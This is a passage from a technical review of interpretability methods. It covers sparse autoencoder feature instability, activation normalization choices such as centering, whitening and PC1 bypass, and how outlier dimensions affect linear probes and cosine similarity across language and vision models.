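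In their experiments, removing a random set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This appears to contradict the importance inversion, but removing random sets reveals little about the features at the top of a ranking. If a dictionary of this size also has about 65 tiles, they make up only 4% of its roughly 1,600 unstable features. Delisle and Tan's weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across the whole dictionary is consistent with the removal result.

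PC1 also seems to have held a smaller share of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their TopK dictionary has an FVU of 0.108, about 24 times the value that Delisle and Tan report for GPT-2 but close to their content FVU of 0.14. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance and the dictionary had reconstructed it well, the FVU would have been far lower. PC1's share may be smaller because the texts differed in length, because the inputs were normalized by their mean and standard deviation, or both.

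Individual unstable features rarely recur across runs, but the subspace they span is largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as its own. Unstable features also occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of d compared with 80–81%.

In one synthetic example, the data had 32 dimensions and came from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because several sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well.

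Tiles are a related case, but they extend into many dimensions besides the single one they rebuild, and their contributions there have to cancel. Delisle and Tan measured how much the subspaces spanned by PC1-aligned features overlap between runs, where 1 means that they coincide. The overlap was 0.36 in Qwen, compared with 0.04 expected by chance, and 0.68 in GPT-2, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. The runs therefore share some structure outside PC1, but much less than a reproducible subspace would require.

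Combining several training runs looks like a promising way to reduce the remaining instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. During this training, some features drifted back toward directions that recur less often, which suggests these directions help reconstruction.

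## Normalization choices before dictionary learning

The mean offset and PC1 cause most of the problems described so far. How much harm they do depends on how researchers prepare the activations before training an autoencoder. Researchers often combine the usual preparation steps, which have similar names but act on different kinds of outlier. Some also change which errors the training loss penalizes most.

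### Seven operations on one vector

A toy dataset of eight tokens with three coordinates shows the differences. Coordinate 1 is 99 or 101, and each value occurs once with each of four pairs for coordinates 2 and 3, which are (11, 9), (9, 11), (−9, −11) and (−11, −9). The mean is μ = (100, 0, 0) and the variances are 1, 101 and 101, so γ = 100/√203 ≈ 7. Coordinates 2 and 3 rise and fall together, which makes PC1 the diagonal v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, with w1 = 200/203 ≈ 0.985. The example token is x = (101, 11, 9).

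The mildest normalization multiplies every activation in the dataset by the same number. A common choice is c = √(d / average ‖x‖²), which makes the average squared length equal to d. Here c ≈ 0.0171 and cx = (1.73, 0.19, 0.15). All four kinds of outlier remain, because γ, w1 and FVU depend only on ratios. Every squared error in the loss shrinks by the same factor c², so their relative sizes stay the same. Scaling is still useful for autoencoders with an L1 penalty, because the same penalty strength then works for models with very different activation sizes. It also makes the mean offset smaller in absolute terms, so the decoder bias has less far to move during training.

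Per-token normalization scales each token by its own factor. The simplest form, x′ = √d·x/‖x‖, gives every token length √d. The example becomes (1.72, 0.19, 0.15), almost the same as before, because all eight tokens have similar lengths. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the token's entries and then divides by their standard deviation, which gives (1.41, −0.68, −0.73). The subtraction matters here only because the example has just three coordinates. With 4,096, an entry of 100 would raise the token's average by only 0.02.

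The per-token factor has a large effect on massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the activation vector of a token that carries them has a length of about 3,000, versus about 32 for an ordinary token. After normalization, both have length 64. If the loss uses the normalized activations, an error of a given size in the original activations then counts about 9,000 times less at the long token than at an ordinary one. PC1 also usually stops dominating the variance, since one such token in 128 can contribute only about 1/128 of the total. But a coordinate that is large at every token stays large, so normalization doesn't remove the mean offset.

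An autoencoder that normalizes activation lengths must save the original lengths if its reconstructions will go back into the model. The BatchTopK autoencoders in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, multiply each activation by √d/‖x‖ before encoding and undo this scaling after decoding.

Mean-centering turns the example into x − μ = (1, 11, 9). This removes the large mean and leaves the other three kinds of outlier. The loss does not change, because the decoder adds μ back and the error is still x − x̂. Centering only gives training a better starting point, so initializing the decoder bias to μ has the same effect.

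Dropping tokens removes other tokens from the training data but leaves the example unchanged at (101, 11, 9). Researchers drop the first position, all special tokens, or every token whose activation vector is longer than some multiple of the median length. This removes massive activations, but it removes a dominant PC1 only if the dropped tokens caused it. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position lowers PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, the share falls from 77% to 67%, and then to 15% when the other special tokens are also dropped. Because the loss excludes dropped tokens, training does not constrain the autoencoder's output on them.

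Per-coordinate standardization computes (x_j − μ_j)/σ_j for each coordinate j, which gives (1, 1.09, 0.90). It removes large means and large variances, and multiplies the squared error on coordinate j by 1/σ_j². It doesn't remove correlations, so coordinates 2 and 3 still have a correlation of 0.98 and PC1 accounts for 66% of the variance.

Massive activations also make standardization suppress information from ordinary tokens. Suppose a coordinate spikes to 2,600 at one token in 128 and otherwise varies by about 0.5. Its standard deviation is about 229, almost entirely because of the spike. Standardization reduces the spike to 11.3, but it also reduces the ordinary variation to 0.002, so the dictionary's reconstruction loss barely increases if it fails to represent what ordinary tokens encode there.

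Whitening applies the same idea along principal components. Let the columns of V be the principal components and let the diagonal matrix Λ hold their variances. Then

x′ = Λ^(−1/2)·Vᵀ(x − μ).

The deviation (1, 11, 9) has coefficients of 14.1, 1.41 and 1 along the three components. These happen to equal the components' standard deviations, so x′ = (1, 1, 1). Whitening removes the large mean, stops high-variance coordinates and PC1 from dominating, and shrinks massive activations much as standardization does. A loss in whitened units penalizes relative errors equally in every direction, including directions that contain mostly noise. To limit the weight on these noisy directions, researchers add a small constant ε to each variance.

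PC1 bypass removes a single direction. The autoencoder receives Q(x − μ), where Q = I − vvᵀ, and the example becomes (1, 11, 9) − (0, 10, 10) = (1, 1, −1). After decoding, the method adds back the mean and the exact PC1 component of the original activation:

x̂ = μ + b_dec + Dz + vvᵀ(x − μ).

Once the first principal component (PC1) is removed, the features no longer have to reconstruct it, but the loss still weights the remaining directions by their original variance. High-variance coordinates and massive activations lose only the part that lies along PC1.

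| Operation | (101, 11, 9) becomes | Large mean | High-variance coordinate | Massive activation | Dominant PC1 | Change in what the loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar | (1.73, 0.19, 0.15) | stays | stays | stays | stays | none |
| Per-token length √d | (1.72, 0.19, 0.15) | stays | stays | shrinks to ordinary length | goes if long tokens cause it | long tokens count less |
| Mean-centering | (1, 11, 9) | goes | stays | stays | stays | none |
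| Dropping extreme tokens | (101, 11, 9) | stays | stays | goes | goes if those tokens cause it | dropped tokens count for nothing |
| Standardization | (1, 1.09, 0.90) | goes | goes | shrinks | goes only if it lies on one coordinate | error on each coordinate is divided by its variance |
| Whitening | (1, 1, 1) | goes | goes | shrinks | goes | error on each component is divided by its variance |
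| PC1 bypass | (1, 1, −1) | goes | loses its part along PC1 | loses its part along PC1 | goes | features need not rebuild PC1 |

Some of these steps add no computation after training. Gerasimov and colleagues train on activations normalized by a fixed mean and standard deviation, then fold these into the autoencoder's weights so that it accepts raw activations. They also rescale the decoder columns to length one and adjust the encoder to compensate. Because the whole dataset shares a single standard deviation, every column needs the same factor, and TopK still selects the same features. After standardization or whitening, the columns would need different factors, which would reorder the scores and change which features TopK selects. Per-token normalization cannot be folded into the weights because its factor depends on the input.

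### What released dictionaries do

For their 2024 dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers multiplied all activations by a single scalar so that their average squared length was d. Simon and colleagues cite the same work for rescaling each token's activation to length √d. The two methods are easy to confuse because both target a squared length of d, but only the per-token version shrinks massive activations.

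OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries use activations that are "centered and normalized", another phrase that can mislead. Delisle and Tan describe the procedure as subtracting the average of each token's own entries and then normalizing the vector's length, which is essentially LayerNorm. This subtraction does not remove the dataset mean μ, but a separate decoder bias can.

Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, three public suites of dictionaries, exclude start, end and padding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes 14 groups of TopK autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team filters out activations with extremely large norms, which it found mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, often at the first token. The paper does not give the cutoff.

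Delisle and Tan measured how much these choices matter by dividing content FVU by total FVU on texts of 128 tokens. A ratio of 1 means that total FVU, the usual score, accurately measures the content error.

| Suite | Model tested | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
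| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 4–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, filtered | Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

A dictionary with a ratio near 1 can still be inaccurate. The Llama Scope dictionaries leave 32–44% of the content variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for the same model has a ratio of 31 but leaves 26% unexplained, though it allows 64 active features, about twice as many as the Llama Scope dictionaries. The ratio also depends on the units. For one GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI, it is 1.03 for normalized activations but 10.9 after restoring the original lengths.

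The ratio for Gemma Scope varies between layers, which the median does not show. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio is 1.56 for all four dictionaries tested, whatever their size or sparsity. The formula 1/(1 − w1) gives the same ratio for all four because they share the same w1.

Qwen-Scope's high unfiltered ratio comes from applying the dictionaries to tokens that their makers had excluded from training. At layer 7, the total FVU over all tokens is above 1, so predicting the average activation for every token would give a smaller error. At layer 18, when Delisle and Tan exclude the extreme tokens, one dictionary's content FVU falls from 15.7 to 0.28, but its total FVU rises from 0.15 to 0.28. The correct evaluation therefore looks worse on total FVU, which is the usual score.

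The missing cutoff is harmless in early and middle layers. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens, about one per text, so no token's length lies between 5 and 20 times the median. But at layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the ratio at 4, so anyone using these dictionaries in late layers would need to know the cutoff.

Text length also acts as a kind of preprocessing. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, the ratio falls from 8.1 on 128-token texts to 1.5 on 2,049-token contexts. PC1's share of the variance falls from 88% to 33%, while content FVU changes only from 0.19 to 0.18.

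### Centering where the mean is large

The strongest evidence for mean-centering comes from the protein model ESM3, where γ is about 8 in the layer tested. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes with 16 active features per token and checked them against 187 biological concepts from the SwissProt protein database. They counted a concept as found if some feature detected it with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7.

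| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary thus found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Features from centered dictionaries were also more consistent, meaning that the inputs that most strongly activated a feature were more similar to one another. On synthetic data with known feature directions and γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest learned feature was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without it.

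LayerNorm with rescaling to √d did much worse. In ESM3 it reduced dead features from about 75% to about 20%, but the dictionary found fewer concepts than one trained on raw activations. On the synthetic data it neither prevented dead features nor improved recovery of the true directions. These results fit the geometry, since ESM3's token activations already have similar lengths, and normalizing them raises γ by a median factor of only 1.1 and leaves the offset in place. The drop in dead features probably comes from the shorter μ, which the bias can match sooner.

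These gains do not occur in most language models, whose activations have little offset to remove. Centering made almost no difference to feature death in GPT-2 and Pythia. It is still a sensible default because it does not change the loss or the compute needed to run the autoencoder.

Massive activations can make the mean a bad center. If one token in 128 has a spike of 2,600 in one coordinate, the mean shifts by about 20 along that coordinate. Subtracting the mean then gives every ordinary token an offset of about −20 there, while an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 32. In four of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues studied, extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times too long, and in three of those four the mean also pointed in a clearly different direction.

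The proposed remedy is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. Because it minimizes distances rather than squared distances, it stays close to the ordinary tokens as long as fewer than half of the tokens are extreme. The table gives the share of features dead at initialization in the layers where the choice mattered most.

| Model | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
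|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 58% | 92% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 88% | 59% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 55% | 89% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 35% | 88% | 0% |

In the other 15 models, the mean and the geometric median agreed closely. A sample of 500 tokens was enough to compute the geometric median, so there is little reason to prefer the mean when extreme tokens are present.

### One coordinate in a model of birdsong

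OSU NLP Group's debugging note, *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations*, gives a practical example of a mean offset. It describes TopK autoencoders trained on Bird-MAE (d = 1,024), a transformer for bird recordings. About 80% of the features were dead from the start of training, which suggests a problem with the activations rather than the training procedure.

The diagnosis began by comparing a histogram of all entries in 300,000 Bird-MAE activations with one for DINOv3, whose activations were known to work. Bird-MAE's histogram had a separate cluster of very large values, all from coordinate 296. They ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while most other coordinates stayed between −10 and 10. This coordinate's mean is large relative to its variation, so it is the kind of outlier that raises γ. Tracing the large values through the network showed that the first MLP block wrote them and later blocks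 left them there.

The note's solution was to record activations after the LayerNorm in front of each MLP block. The learned gain for coordinate 296 is close to zero, which removes the outlier at that point. Normalization alone would have left it dominant. With an entry of 3,500, the standard deviation of a token's entries is about 109, so before the gains apply, LayerNorm turns the outlier into about 32 and an ordinary entry of 10 into less than 0.1.

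OSU NLP Group reports that training worked normally on activations recorded after LayerNorm, but does not give the new percentage of dead features. The group also recommends recording after LayerNorm in general, which is a broader claim than this case supports. The comparison did not include mean-centering, which addresses the same kind of outlier. The two methods also produce different dictionaries. A dictionary trained on activations recorded after LayerNorm describes the input of a single MLP block, with each coordinate weighted by that block's gains, and its reconstruction cannot simply replace the residual stream. This weighting can be an advantage when studying what a particular MLP block receives.

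### Whitening trades fidelity for other qualities

When a few directions hold nearly all the variance, centering is not always enough. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening if the effective rank of the centered activations is below about 2% of d. With whitening, no features were dead at initialization in any model they tested, including Evo1, where 73% were dead after centering. Standardizing each coordinate still left 49% dead in Evo1 because it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. The 2% threshold is only a warning sign, since three of the eight models below it had almost no dead features after centering alone.

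Full whitening may also be unnecessary for Evo1. Simon and colleagues varied the degree of whitening by replacing each variance λ with λ^(1−α), where α = 1 is full whitening, and the dead features were gone by about α = 0.6. Partial whitening keeps some of the original emphasis on high-variance directions, which may contain more of the structure that researchers want to decompose.

Whitening can also improve dictionaries when dead features are not a problem. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compared autoencoders with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using tests from the benchmark SAEBench. Sparse probing measures how well single features can classify texts. SCR measures whether deleting features removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. TPP measures whether deleting the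 features for one class leaves the other classes intact.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Prediction quality preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

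Sparse probing improved by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, which is clearly significant. TPP rose by 372% for ReLU autoencoders, but from only 0.021, and they still scored below an ordinary TopK autoencoder. For TopK, neither SCR nor TPP changed significantly. Variance explained fell by about 5% for both types.

The reason for the improvement is unclear. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives equal importance to all directions, some of which may be noise. But they reverse the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so the squared error still weights directions by their original variance. In their setup, whitening instead changes the encoder's input, the starting point of training and, for ReLU autoencoders, the sparsity penalty. Their other explanation, that uncorrelated inputs make training easier, fits this procedure better. The main evidence for it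 is a two-dimensional simulation in which the sparsest solution matched the true features only after whitening.

Their results also provide little evidence about extreme outliers. The autoencoders explained 81–84% of the variance on average, so if they reconstructed PC1 well, PC1 cannot have held much more than that. In the most affected models, PC1 holds 97–99.9% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan tested several normalization steps in such models. All their dictionaries start from centered activations. The table gives content FVU over all tokens, computed after reversing each step. The bypass dictionaries use 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient, or 64 numbers per token.

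| Preparation | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| LayerNorm | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Extreme tokens dropped in training | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

The choice between centering, whitening and bypass makes a large difference to accuracy only in Qwen, where whitening reduces content error by 39% and bypass by 38%. The two results are similar because whitening mainly shrinks PC1. Delisle and Tan set ε to 0.0001 times PC1's variance, and this ε is hundreds of times the variance of an average content direction in Qwen, so whitening divides most directions by nearly the same number. Total FVU nonetheless rises to 2.4 times its original value, because even a small relative error along PC1 is large in the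 original units.

Dropping extreme tokens produced the worst results in the table, but mostly at the dropped tokens. On the remaining tokens, it slightly improved content FVU in three models, for example from 0.136 to 0.134 in GPT-2, but in Qwen content FVU rose from 0.278 to 0.343. Delisle and Tan removed activations with norms more than ten times the median, but the measured errors imply that PC1 still held about 95% of the variance at the remaining tokens. A dictionary trained without extreme tokens is safe to insert into a model only if the extreme activations bypass it unchanged.

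### Training around PC1

PC1 bypass has the largest measured effect on which features look important. In the seven models that show the importance inversion, it raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the two Gemma-2 models, sharing rose only slightly, from 87% to 93.5% and from 92% to 94.5%. Sharing reached only 65% in a separate series of ten GPT-2 runs and 68% at layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B.

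Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders, autoencoders that encode two activation vectors together, such as those from two layers. Removing the first principal component (PC1) from both vectors raised top-50 sharing to 83–93%, but scaling each vector separately left it at 2–3%. Removing a random direction did no better than rescaling.

Reconstruction also improves, though usually only slightly. Content FVU fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The increase in loss from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions fell by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–11% in the others. Part of the gain comes from the PC1 coefficient, which adds one number to the 64 features. With the total held at 64 numbers, 68–80% of the gain remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99% in Qwen.

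In GPT-2, 84% of the total improvement from bypass came from ordinary tokens. Bypass also cut the average squared content error from 247 to 106 at tokens with massive activations, where tiles fill nearly all the active slots without bypass, but such tokens are rare. In Qwen, two-thirds of the improvement came from tokens with very large norms.

In a grammar test, bypass made edits to features selected by importance more successful in three of four models. Delisle and Tan chose up to five features from the top 50 and copied their scores from one sentence into another whose subject differed in number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a similar edit based on a different noun in the sentence did not. With the ordinary ranking, the success rate was 0% in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 and Qwen. Bypass raised it to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in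 Qwen. Doubling the strength of the edits raised the rates in GPT-2 and Qwen to 49% and 30%. The rate in Gemma-2-2B was about 64% with or without bypass.

The other benefits of bypass are less consistent. In GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models tested, descriptions of the top features became better at predicting where those features activate, but in Llama-3.1-8B they became worse, with the score falling from 0.84 to 0.74. When Delisle and Tan used 20 features to classify texts by topic or sentiment, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In the vision model DINOv2-base, bypass reduced content FVU by only 3%, and the share of all active features that recur between runs fell from 29% to 17%.

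Analysts can get most of the benefit without retraining an existing dictionary. They compute PC1 from a sample of activations and exclude every feature whose squared alignment with PC1 is at least 0.01 before ranking the rest. This removes only 0.7–3.9% of live features. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5–96% recur in another run. With exclusion, success rates in the grammar test were 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen, similar to those with bypass.

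Excluding features from the ranking doesn't change the dictionary or its reconstruction, so tiles still occupy active slots. Ablating a top-50 feature also has less effect after the exclusion, raising GPT-2's loss by 0.013 on average instead of 0.097. The smaller figure is probably more realistic, since the larger one came mostly from breaking the cancellation between tiles.

### Removing something the model uses

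One objection to these remedies is that the model produces the outliers and depends on them, so a dictionary trained without them might not describe the real network. Models do depend on them. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1's coefficient at its average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4, while doing the same to random directions hardly changed it. Even the smallest increase among the eight models tested, in Gemma-2-2B, was about 0.18.

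This part of the objection doesn't apply to bypass, which removes PC1 only from the autoencoder's input. The model still receives the original PC1 component along with the reconstruction, and it predicts text better than it does with an ordinary autoencoder. Centering and whitening are equally harmless in this respect if the output step reverses them. Dropping tokens is harmless only if the dropped activations pass through unchanged.

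Restoring the component at the same layer matters. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the output of an early MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B and restored the original coefficient many layers later. The loss was 10.9 without the restoration and 10.8 with it, compared with 2.6 for the intact model. By then, the layers in between had already computed their outputs without a signal they depend on.

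The objection is stronger when a dictionary is meant to explain the model. After bypass, no feature has to represent PC1, so an account that lists only features can omit the signal behind the model's attention sinks. It also loses some information about the text's structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear model given the full activation can predict 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token is, but only 19% without PC1. Most of that difference probably reflects whether a token comes first, since Llama's PC1 mainly marks the start of the text.

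The saved PC1 coefficient still contains this information. An analyst can ablate the coefficient or trace its effects, as with a feature. Unlike a set of tiles, it means the same thing in every training run.

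## Probes and similarity measures when coordinates differ in scale

A trained probe can handle coordinates of very different sizes because training can give a large coordinate a small weight. Cosine similarity has no weights, so a few large coordinates can determine most of its value. Outlier dimensions therefore distort similarity scores much more than they reduce probe accuracy, though they also make a probe's weights easy to misread.

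### Weight, contribution and lost accuracy

When researchers call a coordinate important to a probe, they can mean any of three quantities:

- **Weight** is the number w_j by which the probe multiplies the coordinate.
- **Contribution** is the weight times the coordinate's standard deviation, w_j·σ_j. It measures how much the coordinate changes the probe's score from one token to another.
- **Lost accuracy** is how much worse the probe classifies without the coordinate.

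Suppose two coordinates are equally informative about a label y but have standard deviations of 100 and 1. The label is +1 for half of the tokens and −1 for the other half. The coordinates are 100u₁ and u₂, where each u equals 0.6y plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Either coordinate alone classifies 77.3% of tokens correctly. With weights of 0.01 and 1, the two coordinates affect a linear probe's score equally. The score is then u₁ + u₂, and accuracy rises to 85.6%.

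The two coordinates contribute equally, and removing either one lowers the probe's performance by 8.3 percentage points, even though the second coordinate's weight is 100 times as large as the first's.

Two coordinates can contribute equally to a probe's score even if only one is necessary for its accuracy. If both coordinates had the same noise, u₁ and u₂ would be identical. Each could still contribute half of the score, but a probe retrained without one of them would be just as accurate.

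Accuracy also depends on how we remove a coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 1,000, which the probe's bias cancels. Setting the coordinate to zero without retraining the probe lowers every score by 10, so the probe assigns almost every token to the same class and accuracy drops to 50%. Setting it to its mean instead gives the correct accuracy of 77.3%.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ranked coordinates by |w_j·x_j|, the magnitude of the weight times the value, because weights alone are misleading. This corrects for scale but also counts the constant part of a value. For example, a coordinate that equals 1,000 at every token can score highly even though it never helps tell two tokens apart.

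An L2 penalty favors the large coordinate. To contribute an amount a to the score, the first coordinate needs a weight of a/100 and the second needs a weight of a, so the penalty on the second weight is 10,000 times as large. The table shows the ridge probe that minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖w‖².

| λ | Weights | Contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0044 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 85.6% |
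| 1 | 0.0053 and 0.21 | 0.53 and 0.21 | 83.4% |
| 100 | 0.0059 and 0.0038 | 0.59 and 0.0038 | 77.5% |

At λ = 1, the second coordinate has 39 times the weight of the first, while the first has 2.6 times the contribution of the second. Neither ranking reveals that they are equally informative. At λ = 100, the probe has almost stopped using the second coordinate, and ranking by weight now puts the first one on top. (If the loss sums the errors instead of averaging them, a given λ has less effect as the number of examples grows.)

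Gradient-based training also favors large coordinates, even without a penalty. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent increases the first coordinate's contribution 10,000 times as fast as the second's. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, which still makes the first contribution grow 100 times as fast. If training stops early, the probe can therefore make too little use of small coordinates.

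### Standardization and covariance correction

After standardization, both coordinates in the example have a standard deviation of 1. Ridge regression then gives them equal weights at every λ, and accuracy stays at 85.6%. Without a penalty, standardization changes the weights of a fully trained least-squares probe but not its predictions, because the weights adjust to cancel any rescaling. Standardization helps by changing the effect of the penalty and the speed of training. However, it also enlarges coordinates that contain only faint noise.

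The problem with a difference-in-means probe is that it puts a large rather than a small weight on a large coordinate. In the example, the class means differ by (120, 1.2), and the probe uses these differences as its weights. The coordinates contribute 12,000 and 1.2, so the second has almost no influence and accuracy is 77.3%.

Correcting for the covariance solves this. The corrected probe, known as linear discriminant analysis, uses

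w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Here the within-class variances are 6,400 and 0.64, so the weights become 0.019 and 1.9. Their ratio is again 1 to 100, and accuracy returns to 85.6%.

Standardizing each coordinate before taking the difference in means would work equally well in this example, but not for an outlier direction that spans several coordinates. The covariance correction handles both cases. If a matrix Q rotates the activations, the corrected weights become (QΣQᵀ)⁻¹Q(μ₁ − μ₀) = QΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), so they rotate with the data and every score stays the same.

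Ridge regression lies between the two kinds of probe. When the classes are equally common, its weights are proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where S is the total covariance and I is the identity matrix. The weights point in the same direction as the corrected weights when λ = 0, and along the difference in means when λ is far larger than every variance.

The correction requires a good estimate of the covariance Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when d = 4,096. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse. Adding a multiple of I makes it invertible but brings back some of the bias toward large coordinates.

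### The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures whether two activations point in the same direction. It is a sum over coordinates,

cos(u, v) = Σ_j u_j·v_j / (‖u‖·‖v‖),

so one can calculate how much each coordinate adds. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models. They found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominate the later layers. Recent papers still cite this result as the reason for caution with similarity measures.

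A coordinate can dominate the average cosine similarity without affecting which pairs are most similar. Suppose every activation has the same value c in one coordinate, and its other entries form a vector of length L. If these vectors have cosine similarity ρ for a given pair, the full similarity is (c² + ρL²)/(c² + L²). When c = 3L, this equals (9 + ρ)/10, so all similarities fall between 0.8 and 1 but keep their order. The order can change if the coordinate varies widely across activations.

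Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and recomputed the similarities. The last two columns show the share of the variation in the original similarities that the recomputed ones explain.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Explained without the top one | Explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
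| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT, one of the 768 coordinates determines nearly all of the differences between pairs. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, the coordinates left after removing the top three still explain more than 99% of the variation.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the model depends on these coordinates as much as the similarity measure does. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and outliers often had more effect than ordinary coordinates.

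A model may still depend on its outliers. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two of them in every layer of a fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect. Removing a coordinate in only one late layer is less disruptive because it leaves most of the network's computation intact.

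Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between activations with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs, such as how similar two nouns are in meaning. Standardizing the activations improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers have very high variance. Ranking each activation's entries and correlating the ranks improved agreement in every layer, though often by less than standardization.

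Earlier researchers had concluded from falling similarity scores that late layers lose information about word meaning. After standardization, late layers matched the human ratings about as well as middle layers did, so the similarity measure had caused the apparent decline.

### Similarity in newer models

In most newer models, dominant coordinates do have a noticeable effect on predictions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They selected coordinates whose typical size places them among the most extreme 1% of all values, which gave 4 to 38 per model. Setting these to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, accuracy fell by less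 than half a percentage point. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Evidence from newer models is less direct for similarity measures. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) study models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. They center the activations for every measure they report, citing Timkey and van Schijndel, and report that leaving out outlier dimensions improves their method's predictions.

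Chakraborty and colleagues found that, on average, the largest coordinate in the last layer has about 9% of the variance and the next four together have 10%. These figures allow a rough estimate of the largest coordinate's effect on dot products between centered activations. For two unrelated tokens, a coordinate's share of the variation in the dot product is proportional to the square of its variance, if the coordinates are uncorrelated. If about 4,000 other coordinates shared the remaining 81% equally, the largest coordinate would account for about 75% of the variation. Correlations among the others would probably lower this figure. Even so, a coordinate with a modest share of the variance can strongly influence similarity, so centering alone is not a safe remedy.

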